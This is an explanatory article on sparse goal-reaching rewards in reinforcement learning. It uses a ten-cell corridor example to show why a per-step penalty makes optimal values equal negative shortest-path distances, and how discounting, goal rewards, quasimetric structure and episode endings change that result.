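# Sparse goal-reaching rewards and credit assignment: why a penalty per step turns values into negative shortest-path distances

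## Goals, rewards, values and the credit assignment problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from a numerical signal, the reward. Nobody shows the agent the right decisions, so it tries actions and changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. In many tasks, the agent has to reach a goal, such as getting to the exit of a maze or moving an object to a target position on a table, and a common choice is to give it a reward of −1 for every step until it succeeds. Under fairly mild conditions, the ideal value of a state, which is the highest total reward the agent can get from there, is then minus the length of the shortest path to the goal. This reward is easy to write, but agents struggle to learn from it when the goal is far away.

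### States, actions and returns

At each time step the agent observes a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then produces a reward and a next state. These may be random, but their probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which makes the process a Markov decision process. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state until the agent reaches the goal or a step limit.

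As an example, an agent moves through a corridor of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, with the goal at cell 9. It can move left or right one cell per step, and moving left at cell 0 does nothing. From cell 6, it can also take a one-way drop to cell 2 in a single step. Nothing is random. The shortest-path distance d(s, g) is the smallest number of steps in which the agent can get from s to g. Because of the drop, d(6, 2) is 1 while d(2, 6) is 4, so distance depends on direction. The goal can also move to another cell, in which case moving right at cell 9 does nothing either.

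The step penalty, or 0/-1 reward, is -1 for every step the agent takes before reaching the goal, and 0 from then on. The step from cell 8 into cell 9 starts outside the goal, so its reward is also -1. The main alternative is the goal reward, or 0/1 reward, which is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

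Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its undiscounted value. At γ = 1 there is no discounting, and under the step penalty the sum stays finite only if the agent eventually reaches the goal or the episode ends. An agent that walks from cell 7 to the goal collects -1 twice, for a return of -2 without discounting and -1.9 with γ = 0.9.

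### Values and the Bellman equation

A value function gives the expected return from each state under a particular policy. V* is the value function of the best policy. The Q-function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Q is more convenient for making decisions, because an agent that knows Q* (the Q-function of the best policy) only has to choose the action with the highest Q*-value in its current state. With V* alone, it would also need to know where each action leads.

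Both functions obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. In words, the value of a state under the best policy equals the reward for the best next action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. In symbols, with P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of landing in s′:

V*(s) = max over a of ( r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) )

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)

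The sums run over all possible next states. At cell 8, with no discounting, going right yields -1 plus the value of the goal, which is 0, for a total of -1. Going left yields -1 plus the value of cell 7, which is at most -1 because the agent must take at least one more step from there, so the total is at most -2. Right is therefore the best action, and V*(8) = -1.

The equation relates each value to its neighbours, and learning algorithms exploit this. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, starts from arbitrary estimates. After every step it moves the estimate Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards a target made from the reward just received and the current estimate for the next state:

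Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) )

Updating one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. The update also takes the maximum over next actions, regardless of what the agent did next, so the agent can learn off-policy, which means learning about the best policy from data that a worse policy produced.

### Making the goal an input

A value function for cell 9 is useless once the goal moves to cell 4. An agent with changing errands, such as a delivery robot, would have to begin again for each new destination. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, dealt with this by treating the goal as one more input. The algorithm, DG learning, has no reward function at all. It estimates a quantity that Kaelbling, in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, defines as the expected number of steps needed to get from s to g by starting with action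 a and continuing with the best policy:

DG*(s, a, g) = 0 if s = g, and otherwise 1 + Σ P(s′ | s, a) min over a′ of DG*(s′, a′, g)

This is the Bellman equation for Q* with γ set to 1 and the signs reversed, so a cost of 1 per step replaces the reward of -1, and a minimum replaces the maximum. The policy now maps the agent's current state and its goal state to an action.

Taking the goal as an input also lets the agent learn about every goal from a single step. A step from cell 3 to cell 4 has the same result whichever goal the agent is pursuing, so it can be used to update the estimates for all ten possible goals. Kaelbling called this all-goals updating, a precursor of hindsight relabelling. The extra updates don't help with the current goal, but they help when the goal changes. On moving goals, DG learning with all-goals updating needed about a tenth as much data as ordinary Q-learning.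 Kaelbling conjectured, but did not prove, that the procedure converges under restrictions like those for Q-learning.

The table takes a lot of memory because it needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. For the corridor that is 210 numbers (two actions in each of ten cells, plus the drop, times ten goals). For a grid of a thousand by a thousand cells with four actions it is four trillion, and an agent that sees camera images could never fill a table. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the table with a single parametric function V(s, g; θ), whose parameters θ are shared by all states and goals. One of the paper's training methods arranges observed values by state and goal, factors them into a vector for each state and a vector for each goal, and then learns to predict those vectors from the states and goals. The resulting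 function gave usable values for goals that had not occurred in training. A table cannot do this, because each entry keeps its initial value until experience updates it. Most later work on goal-reaching uses this form, with V(s, g), Q(s, a, g) and a policy that takes both the state and the goal as input.

### Why designers prefer a success test

Once the goal is an input, the designer has to say what counts as reaching it. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, attach to each goal g a test f_g(s) that is 1 if state s satisfies the goal and 0 if it does not. The reward is -1 whenever the test gives 0. The goal may be one exact state, or it may fix only part of the state and leave the rest free. In their robot tasks, an arm has to bring a box or a puck to a target position, and the test checks whether the object lies within a set tolerance of the target;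 where the arm ends up makes no difference. (In those experiments the test looks at the state after the action, so the step that arrives is free and a successful return comes out one point higher than under the convention used for the corridor.)

The alternative is to write a score that measures progress. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a robot to stack one brick on another required a cost function with five fairly complicated terms, each of which needed careful weighting. Writing such a function requires knowing both the task and the learning algorithm well, and when nobody knows what good behaviour looks like, there is nothing to base the score on.

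A score can also be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose the goal is at cell 2, the agent is at cell 5, and the designer rewards the agent for every cell it moves closer in a straight line. Walking left takes three steps and earns a reward each time. Stepping right to cell 6 and then taking the drop requires only two steps, but the first one lowers the score. In *Search on the Replay Buffer*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019) prefer plain goal-reaching tasks partly because a person only has to supply an example of the goal state, whereas extra guidance in the reward can bias the agent towards a worse solution.

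The success test is not always easy to implement, though. In the corridor it only has to compare two cell numbers. When states are images, deciding whether two of them show the same place is a problem in itself, and Eysenbach and colleagues assume an oracle that does this. In either case, the designer doesn't have to describe the route, but the learning algorithm then has to find it from much less information.

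### A number at every step, and still sparse

The step penalty carries little information, even though the agent receives it at every step. Researchers class it as a sparse reward, and Andrychowicz and colleagues describe it as "sparse and not very informative". In the corridor, an agent that starts in cell 0 and presses left eight times goes nowhere and collects eight rewards of -1. An agent that presses right eight times from the same cell reaches cell 8, one step from the goal, and collects the same eight rewards. In general, any stretch of T steps that does not reach the goal has an undiscounted return of -T and a discounted return of -(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). For a fixed γ, both depend only on T, so returns cannot rank two failed attempts of equal length, however close one of them came to the goal.

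Counting non-zero rewards is thus a poor way to measure sparsity, which depends on whether the reward varies with what the agent does. Before the agent first reaches the goal, neither reward varies, because the step penalty is always -1 and the goal reward is always 0. Once the agent has reached the goal, the step penalty distinguishes shorter successful runs from longer ones, since a run of 9 steps returns -9 and a run of 14 returns -14. The failed runs also differ in the states the agent visited, which the reward doesn't reflect. One agent reached cell 8 and the other never left cell 0. Several remedies for sparse rewards use this record of visited states.

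### Credit assignment and exploration

Suppose the agent does arrive. From cell 0 it walks right to cell 6, takes the drop, lands in cell 2 and walks right again to cell 9. The trip takes 14 steps, when 9 would have been enough. The drop caused all five wasted steps, yet it earned the same reward of -1 as each of the thirteen useful moves. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later outcome.

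The term "credit assignment" goes back to Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). A game of chess or checkers ends in a win or a loss that depends on many decisions, and Minsky asked "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" Dividing the credit equally works only when the decisions hardly depend on one another. Minsky gave the example of a system by R. M. Friedberg that tried to write programs of 64 instructions. Whenever a program succeeded, the system made each of its instructions more likely to appear again in the same place. It solved a few extremely simple problems, and took about a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. Minsky thought it did badly because it rewarded instructions one by one, when credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together.

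In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) collect half a dozen later restatements of Minsky's question and find that they agree informally, but that the exact mathematical meaning of "credit" remains unsettled. They treat credit assignment as the problem of estimating, from limited experience, how much an action affects an outcome. The Q-function is the usual proxy for that influence in practice. Correct Q-values would solve the problem in the corridor, because at cell 6 the value of the drop is five points lower than the value of going right. The difficulty is learning correct Q-values from a limited number of runs.

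An agent that has never reached cell 9 has no success to assign credit for, however good its method. Reaching the goal in the first place is the problem of exploration. A recording of one successful run would solve that problem, at least for that starting cell, but the agent would still have to work out which moves in the recording mattered. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a milder form of such help in a task where a robot had to grasp a box and lift it to a target in the air. They started half of the training episodes from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box, because at first they could not train any policy without doing so. This changed which situations the robot encountered, but not the rule for updating its values.

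The two problems often appear together in published work because a distant goal makes both worse. *SpikeCredit* (2026), which proposes carrying credit through time in the internal states of spiking neurons, still describes sparse rewards as a fundamental challenge. It says the weak signal impedes exploration and forces information about value to travel across long stretches of time. A method may reduce one of these difficulties without reducing the other. For example, an agent that reaches cell 9 by chance in its first episode can still need many more episodes before its value estimate for cell 0 reflects the discovery.

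## Why a penalty of one per step makes value equal to negative distance

The correct value for cell 0 is −9, because the goal is nine steps away. The same holds in any task where every action has one fixed result, there is no discounting, and an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal and not before. Under those conditions

V*(s, g) = −d(s, g)

for every state s and every goal g. Eysenbach and colleagues use this identity to read distances off a trained value function. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability*, start from it under the same conditions.

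The first half of the proof shows that no policy can achieve a return above −d. An agent that reaches g after T steps receives −1 on each step, so its return is −T. By the definition of d, T is at least d, so the return is at most −d. A run that never reaches g receives −1 forever, so its return is minus infinity. A policy that picks some of its actions at random gets an average of such returns, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

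The second half shows that some policy achieves a return of −d. An agent that follows a shortest path reaches the goal in d steps and receives −1 for each.

### The shortest-path equation

With a reward of −1, no discounting and only one possible next state for each action, the Bellman equation from the previous section shrinks to V*(s) = max (−1 + V*(s′)), where s′ runs over the states one step away. Replacing V* with −d and reversing the signs gives

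d(s) = 1 + min d(s′), with d(g) = 0

This is the standard equation for shortest paths in a graph, with cells as nodes and moves as arrows between them. For the corridor, it gives these values for a goal at cell 9 and for a goal at cell 2:

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V*(s, 9) | −9 | −8 | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| V*(s, 2) | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |

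The drop doesn't change the first row, because no shortest path to cell 9 uses it. At cell 6, with the goal at cell 9, the Q-values are −3 for right, −5 for left and −8 for the drop, which takes one step and leaves seven more to walk. In the second row, the drop shortens the path to the goal by three steps from each of cells 6 through 9 and by one step from cell 5.

By the equation, from any state other than the goal, the next state with the smallest distance is exactly one step closer to the goal. The best policy always moves to such a state, so it arrives in d steps and never has to accept a worse value now for a better one later. The straight-line score from the previous section lacks this property, since it falls when the agent steps from cell 5 to cell 6 on its way to the drop.

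Correct values also give the exact number of steps each action wastes, which is V*(s) − Q*(s, a) = 1 + d(s′) − d(s). For a goal at cell 9, going right wastes nothing, going left wastes two steps (or one at cell 0, where the agent stays put), and the drop wastes five. When these numbers are added up over a run of T steps that ends at the goal, all the distances cancel except the starting distance d, so the total waste is T − d. The 14-step trip in the previous section wastes 14 − 9 = 5 steps, all due to the drop.

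A learning algorithm starts without d and adjusts its estimates to satisfy the equation. This is enough because d is the only finite solution. Suppose that some finite numbers x(s) satisfy the equation, with x(g) = 0. A walk that always moves to a neighbour with the smallest x lowers x by 1 at each step, so it never visits a cell twice. Since there are finitely many cells, the walk must stop, and it can stop only at the goal. So x(s) is the length of an actual route from s to the goal and cannot be less than d(s). It also cannot be more than d(s), because x rises by at most 1 per step along a shortest path traced back from the goal.

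The agent can also look several steps ahead. If the goal is at least k steps away, d(s) equals k plus the smallest distance to the goal from any state the agent can reach in k steps. For example, the agent can move from cell 0 to cell 3 in three steps, and cell 3 is 6 steps from the goal, so the distance from cell 0 is 3 + 6 = 9. Yamada and colleagues use a continuous-time version, which penalizes the agent for elapsed time instead of for each step.

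### Unequal costs and unreachable goals

The proof also holds when steps have different penalties. The return is then minus the sum of the penalties, and V* is minus the total penalty of the path where that total is smallest. This may not be the path with the fewest steps. Suppose the drop has a penalty of 5 and every other move still has a penalty of 1. An agent going from cell 6 to cell 2 should then walk left for four steps, for a total penalty of 4, instead of taking the drop.

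Loops cause trouble when their total reward is zero or more. Walking right from cell 2 to cell 6 and taking the drop makes a loop of five steps. If the drop gave a reward of 4, the loop's total reward would be zero. If it gave 5, the agent would gain a point on every lap and would do better to circle forever than to reach the goal at cell 9. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, give the usual conditions for deterministic moves, where cost is negative reward. Every state must have a path to the destination, and every loop that avoids the destination must have a positive total cost, though individual steps may have negative costs.

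Loops without a penalty also allow the Bellman equation to have more than one solution. If no step in the corridor had a penalty, a value of 0 everywhere would satisfy the equation, but so would a value of 5 in every cell except the goal, because each of those cells would have a neighbour whose value is also 5. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, examine tasks with loops of zero or negative cost and find that the optimal cost may not satisfy the Bellman equation, that standard algorithms may not converge to it, and that a policy that never reaches the goal may be optimal. A penalty of 1 per step prevents these problems because a loop of n steps always adds a penalty of n.

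The goal may not be reachable. In the corridor, the agent can get from any cell to any other, but if it had no left action, it could not get from cell 7 to cell 2. Every policy starting at cell 7 would then collect −1 forever, so the value would be minus infinity. This agrees with the convention that the distance to an unreachable point is infinite, but Eysenbach and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network cannot output minus infinity. When they clipped the estimates to a fixed range instead, they found the networks hard to train.

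### Random moves

When actions have random results, the arrival time T is random too, but each run still returns −T. The value of a policy is therefore minus its expected arrival time, and V* is minus the smallest expected arrival time that any policy can achieve. Suppose that the corridor floor is slippery, so that a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Each cell then takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 steps on average, and V*(0, 9) is −11.25. Writing h(s) for the smallest expected arrival time, the shortest-path equation becomes

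h(s) = 1 + min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′), with h(g) = 0

which is Kaelbling's equation for DG* with the best action already chosen.

Mathematicians studied this kind of problem long before it was used to train agents. According to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, Eaton and Zadeh were the first to formulate it, for a pursuer who has to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. They treated the two positions together as one state, which turned the moving target into a fixed destination. The problem already had three names when Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis called it the stochastic shortest path problem, the name still used today.

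Their conditions rest on a distinction between two kinds of policy. A proper policy leads to the destination with probability one from every starting state, and an improper policy does not. They assume a finite number of states and require that:

- the agent stays at the destination once it arrives, at no further cost;
- at least one proper policy exists;
- every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one starting state;
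- costs and probabilities vary continuously with the action, in a technical sense that always holds when each state has finitely many actions.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove that the Bellman equation then has exactly one solution with a cost of zero at the destination, and that this solution is the optimal cost, which some proper policy achieves. If we insert any initial estimates into the right-hand side of the equation and keep reinserting the results, the estimates converge to this solution.

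Without discounting, the estimates may converge without any guaranteed rate. In one example, an agent can either stay where it is at a penalty of 1 or move to the destination at a penalty of 2, so each round replaces the estimate x of its total penalty with the smaller of 1 + x and 2. Two different estimates below 1 both rise by 1, so the gap between them does not shrink. With a discount factor γ below 1, each round would multiply the gap by at most γ.

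The step penalty satisfies the third condition. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) notes that if every step's penalty is at least some fixed positive amount, an improper policy has an infinite total penalty from some state. From that state, the agent has a positive probability of never reaching the goal, in which case the penalties accumulate forever. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) points out that the total can still be finite from other states. For example, a policy that goes right in cells 7 and 8 and left everywhere else reaches the goal in two steps from cell 7 but never reaches it from cell 3.

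For a finite task with a step penalty, the remaining condition is therefore that a proper policy exists, and this can fail in quite ordinary tasks. Suppose that every route to the goal crosses a ledge where the agent has a 1 per cent chance of falling into a pit with no way out. Every policy then has an infinite expected total penalty from the start, so a policy that reaches the goal 99 times out of 100 has the same value there as one that never reaches it. If we add a safe route, the best policy takes it, however long it is.

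### Detours and one-way moves

So far the goal has stayed fixed, but the values for different goals also constrain one another. One way to get from s to g is to take a shortest path to some waypoint w, and then a shortest path from w to g. The shortest path from s to g cannot be longer than this route, so

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

This is the triangle inequality, which in terms of values is V*(s, w) + V*(w, g) ≤ V*(s, g). Going from cell 6 to cell 9 by way of cell 2 takes 1 + 7 = 8 steps, while the direct route takes 3. Going from cell 0 to cell 9 by way of cell 4 takes 4 + 5 = 9 steps, the same as the direct route. The two sides are equal whenever w lies on a shortest path from s to g, as *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) notes. The shortest-path equation uses this equality with a waypoint one step away, but the waypoint can also lie halfway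 along the path. The algorithm in *Transitive RL* (2025) uses this idea to learn the length of a long trip from the lengths of two shorter ones.

The argument also works when moves have random outcomes. The agent can follow the best policy for reaching w until it first arrives, then switch to the best policy for reaching g, and the expected times add up. Under the conditions of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, the best policy for g does at least as well without switching. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Learning Temporal Distances* that earlier attempts to define such distances in random environments violate the triangle inequality. This claim is too broad if it includes the smallest expected arrival time, which satisfies the inequality wherever it is finite. Their criticism does apply to distances that some learning methods derive directly from the probability of visiting the goal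 later, and they propose a corrected version.

The drop makes distances in the corridor depend on direction, with d(6, 2) = 1 and d(2, 6) = 4. These distances form a quasimetric, which is a function that is never negative, is zero from any point to itself, and obeys the triangle inequality. Unlike an ordinary metric, a quasimetric need not be symmetric.

Definitions of distance differ on whether two distinct points can be at distance zero. This difference doesn't matter under the step penalty, because reaching a different state always incurs a total penalty of at least 1, as *A space of goals* (2021) argues. It would matter if some steps had no penalty.

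A model that assumes symmetry must assign the same number to both directions between cells 2 and 6. The best compromise is 2.5, which is wrong by 1.5 each way. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *An Inductive Bias for Distances*, saw this effect when they trained value functions on two small grid worlds. Each had one version with a constant reward of −1 and another in which the reward depended on the state and action, so a trip could have a larger total penalty in one direction than in the other. A network that represented states as points in Euclidean space and measured the distance between them could not solve the direction-dependent versions.

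Euclidean distances can fail to match shortest-path distances even when every move is reversible. Pitis and colleagues give an example with four states, like rooms in a ring, where A and D each have a door to B and a door to C. B and C are two steps apart and A is one step from each, so in a Euclidean space of any dimension, A must be halfway between them. The same is true of D, so A and D would have to be at the same point even though they are two steps apart.

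### Every quasimetric is the value function of some task

The negative of the optimal value function is always a quasimetric. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) prove the converse in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*. For every quasimetric on a set of states, there is a goal-reaching task whose optimal values are exactly the negative of that quasimetric.

The proof of the converse constructs a task from any quasimetric d. The agent can jump directly from any state s to any other state s′, with a penalty of d(s, s′). By the triangle inequality, a route with several jumps never has a smaller total penalty than the direct jump, so the direct jump is optimal and V*(s, g) = −d(s, g). Because this task is deterministic, the theorem also implies that if a task with random moves has finite optimal values, some deterministic task has the same ones.

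However, the theorem lets the task designer choose the penalty for each move. With fixed moves and a fixed penalty of 1, the class of possible quasimetrics is smaller. All distances must be whole numbers, and a goal two or more steps away must have another state on the way to it. For example, three states can all be at distance 2 from one another in a valid quasimetric, but no step-penalty task with only those three states can produce it, because the first move out of any state would land on one of the other two, at a distance of 1. Wang and colleagues also define quasimetrics as finite, so a task with unreachable goals fits only if the definition allows infinite distances.

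This structure comes from having many goals. With every cell as a possible goal, the corridor has 90 distances between different cells, and 720 triangle inequalities connect them, one for each choice of start, waypoint and goal. With the goal fixed at cell 9, only nine of those distances remain, and no triangle inequality applies to them, because each inequality also involves the distance from the start to the waypoint. Wang and colleagues note that the value function for a single goal can be any function at all. In a goal-reaching task, each state can be given any total penalty by making its only action lead straight to the goal with that penalty. A penalty of one per step restricts this slightly, since the distances must be whole numbers with no gaps, but however the numbers 1 to 9 are shuffled among cells 0 to 8, some task has them as its distances to cell 9.

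Learning about many goals takes more work than learning about one, but the estimates for different goals can then correct one another. If a learner has good estimates of 4 steps from cell 0 to cell 4 and 5 steps from cell 4 to cell 9, it can reject an estimate of 20 steps from cell 0 to cell 9 without making the trip, because the route through cell 4 takes only about 9.

### Policies that are not optimal

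The triangle inequality is guaranteed only when the policy is optimal. Consider a policy that takes a shortest path for every start and goal, except that when it is in cell 0 and the goal is cell 9, it goes right only one time in twenty and otherwise presses left. It gets from cell 0 to cell 4 in 4 steps and from cell 4 to cell 9 in 5, so going by way of cell 4 would take 9 steps. But its trip from cell 0 to cell 9 takes 28 steps on average, 20 to get out of cell 0 and 8 more to walk from cell 1. An optimal policy for cell 9 would never take longer than the route through cell 4, but a suboptimal policy can, because it may fail to use for one goal what it can already do for another.

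Wang and colleagues prove the same point with three states in a ring, where the agent can either stay or move to the next state. Their policy moves when sent from the first state to the second, or from the second to the third, but stays in place forever when sent from the first to the third. The total penalty is 1 for each short trip and infinite for the long one.

This is a problem for learning because many algorithms estimate the values of their current, imperfect policy and use those estimates to improve it. A network that can represent only quasimetrics can represent the optimal values but may be unable to represent these intermediate ones. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a separate learning method.

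Valieva and Banerjee (2024), in *Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards*, object that a policy as extreme as the one in the ring is unlikely to occur in training. They prove that the triangle inequality holds for policies that make enough progress towards the goal. They state the condition as a requirement on how much the Q-value rises from one step to the next, but in their algebra it becomes a condition on the shortfall, Q* − Q^π, where Q^π is the policy's Q-function. For some positive number m, the shortfall must lie between m and 2m for every state, action and goal. Compared with the optimal values, the two legs of a detour then lose at least 2m in total and the direct trip loses at most 2m, so the inequality still holds.

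This condition is much stricter than it sounds, because the policy must fall noticeably short on every trip, and its largest shortfall can be at most twice its smallest. A policy that has mastered nearby goals but not distant ones fails the condition because its shortfall is zero on some trips. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this pattern as common in goal-reaching agents. The result also needs discounting. At γ = 1, the difference in progress that Valieva and Banerjee require is always zero, so no policy can meet their condition. Their theorem covers a special case, and the general warning still holds.

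### Goals that fix only part of the state

So far, each goal has been a single state, but a goal that fixes only part of the state, such as the position of a puck, is a set of states. When moves have fixed results, the distance to such a goal is the distance to the nearest state in that set. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, prove the corresponding statement for Q-values, that the value for a partial goal is the highest of the values for the exact outcomes that satisfy it.

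The triangle inequality still holds if the waypoint is an exact state and only the final goal is partial, but it can fail when the waypoint is partial. Suppose that cells 1 and 8 have a red floor, and the waypoint is to stand on red. Cell 0 is one step from the nearest red cell, and cell 9 is one step from the red cell 8. Adding these distances gives two steps from cell 0 to cell 9, but the agent needs nine. The first leg ends at cell 1 and the second starts at cell 8, so the sum leaves out the seven steps between them. Similarly, if a waypoint specifies only that a puck is in the middle of a table, a robot may reach it with its arm on the wrong side for the next push.

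Taking the distance from the farthest red cell instead of the nearest would make the inequality hold again, since 1 + 8 = 9, but the resulting bound is often loose. Another remedy is to choose an exact target before measuring distance. Micheli, Sinnathamby and Fleuret do this in *Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with a Planning Quasi-Metric* (2020), where a component called the aimer takes the agent's current state and outputs the goal state that is easiest to reach from it. The choice has to depend on the current state, since the nearest red cell is cell 1 for an agent in cell 0 and cell 8 for an agent in cell 9. Liu and colleagues handle this dependence by also feeding the current state to the part of their network that encodes the goal.

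Wang and colleagues add one extra point to the state space to represent the goal set, with a one-way link from each member of the set to that point. The agent can enter "red" from cell 1 or cell 8, but no path leads out of it, so the false shortcut to cell 9 disappears. They used this method in a task where a car has to reach the top of a hill, and any of a range of positions and speeds counts as success. Their dataset contained 199,888 ordinary steps, and they added 240 links to the extra point.

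## How discounting, goal rewards, episode endings and chance change the result

Most learning algorithms use a discount factor below 1, and the value is then no longer equal to minus the distance. An agent on a shortest path still receives −1 on each of its d steps, but each penalty counts only γ times as much as the one before it. The total is

V*(s, g) = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(d−1)) = −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ)

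No policy can do better when moves have fixed results, since every extra step adds another negative term. States closer to the goal still have higher values, and the best policy still takes a shortest path. But the values no longer fall at a steady rate as the distance grows. For γ = 0.99 they are:

| Distance d | Value without discounting | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −9.56 |
| 100 | −100 | −63.4 |
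| 500 | −500 | −99.34 |
| 1000 | −1000 | −99.996 |
| unreachable | −∞ | −100 |

With discounting, no value can fall below −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 for γ = 0.99. Unreachable goals therefore have a value of −100, which a network can output, instead of negative infinity. However, the value of a goal 1,000 steps away is now only 0.004 higher than that of an unreachable one.

In principle, the value still determines the distance, since d = log(1 + (1 − γ)V*)/log γ. An error of 0.1 in the value changes the calculated distance by about 0.1 steps when the goal is 10 steps away, and by about 15 steps when it is 500 steps away.

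The triangle inequality also still holds, but it is no longer an equality when the waypoint lies on a shortest path. At γ = 0.9, the trip from cell 0 to cell 4 has a value of −3.44 and the trip from cell 4 to cell 9 has a value of −4.10, which add up to −7.53 before rounding. The trip from cell 0 to cell 9 has a higher value, −6.13, because the second leg's penalties come four steps later and are therefore multiplied by γ⁴.

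### The goal reward

Under the goal reward without discounting, every successful run has a return of 1, so the 9-step walk from cell 0 to cell 9 and the 14-step trip that includes the drop are equally good. At cell 6, all three actions have a Q-value of 1, because the agent can still reach the goal after any of them. An agent with correct values could therefore keep taking the drop and walking back, and never reach the goal. When moves are random, the best value of a state is the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from it. Maximizing this probability is sensible for a task like shutting down a reactor, where success matters far more than the number of steps.

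Discounting supplies the reason. The single reward of 1 arrives on step d, after d − 1 steps of delay, so from any state outside the goal

V*(s, g) = γ^(d−1)

At γ = 0.99 this is 0.914 for a goal 10 steps away, 0.370 at 100 steps and 0.0066 at 500. Writing V₋ for the value under the step penalty and V₊ for the value under the goal reward, the two formulas give

V₋ = −(1 − γV₊)/(1 − γ)

Each value is an increasing linear function of the other. Because the relation is linear, it also holds for averages over random arrival times. It includes runs that never reach the goal, for which V₊ is 0 and V₋ is −1/(1 − γ). So if episodes end only at the goal, the two rewards rank all policies identically at any given γ below 1. They can still lead to different behaviour in training, because an initial estimate of 0 for an untried action is optimistic under the step penalty but not under the goal reward.

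### When the episode ends

Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best if episodes end. This matters here because the step penalty and the goal reward seem to differ only by a constant. If episodes never end, adding c to every reward raises the discounted return of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the same. If an episode ends after T steps, the increase is c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), or cT without discounting, and T depends on what the agent does.

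Suppose episodes in the corridor end at cell 9 and a designer adds 2 to every reward. Each step then earns +1 instead of −1, so the best policy is to stay away from cell 9 for as long as possible. Adding 1 makes every reward 0, so all policies tie. If the episode continued forever with the agent resting at cell 9, adding 1 would not change the best policy, because the agent would earn 0 for each step outside the goal and 1 for each step in it.

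*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate experts, includes a task with three states that isolates the effect. The agent can alternate between two of the states until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. In one version every reward is +1, so the agent should keep alternating, and in the other every reward is −1, so it should leave. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards leaving scores very well on the second version but fails the first.

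Designers sometimes add such a constant on purpose. For example, simulated walking robots often get a survival bonus for every step they stay upright. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a two-legged walker, and tested each policy without the bonus. The walker trained with a bonus of 1 did best by a wide margin. With no bonus, the algorithm had too much trouble finding a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5, the walker collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward.

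With a step penalty, an agent can get a higher return by failing early than by reaching the goal if another exit also ends the episode. Suppose a longer corridor has the goal 30 steps ahead of the agent and a hatch 3 steps behind the agent, and falling through the hatch ends the episode. Walking to the hatch gives a return of −3 and walking to the goal gives −30, so the best policy is to walk to the hatch. The identity between value and distance does not apply here because it requires that only the goal can end an episode.

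The designer can add a separate penalty for falling. Without discounting, this penalty has to exceed 27. At γ = 0.99, the return is −2.97 for falling and −26.03 for reaching the goal, so a penalty on the last step has to exceed about 23.5. The designer can also let the step penalties continue after the fall, as if the agent stayed under the hatch forever. The return for falling is then −100 at γ = 0.99 and minus infinity without discounting, the same as for any other run that never reaches the goal.

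*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) uses a version of the second option for adversarial imitation learning, in which a network learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's and rewards the agent for resembling the expert. It gives the state after the end of an episode its own learned reward, r_end, and marks that state with an extra input. The return from the last step is then its own reward plus γ r_end/(1 − γ). For the hatch, with r_end = −1 and γ = 0.99, this is −1 − 99 = −100. In practice, inserting this sum directly was much less stable than letting the algorithm learn the end state's value by bootstrapping.

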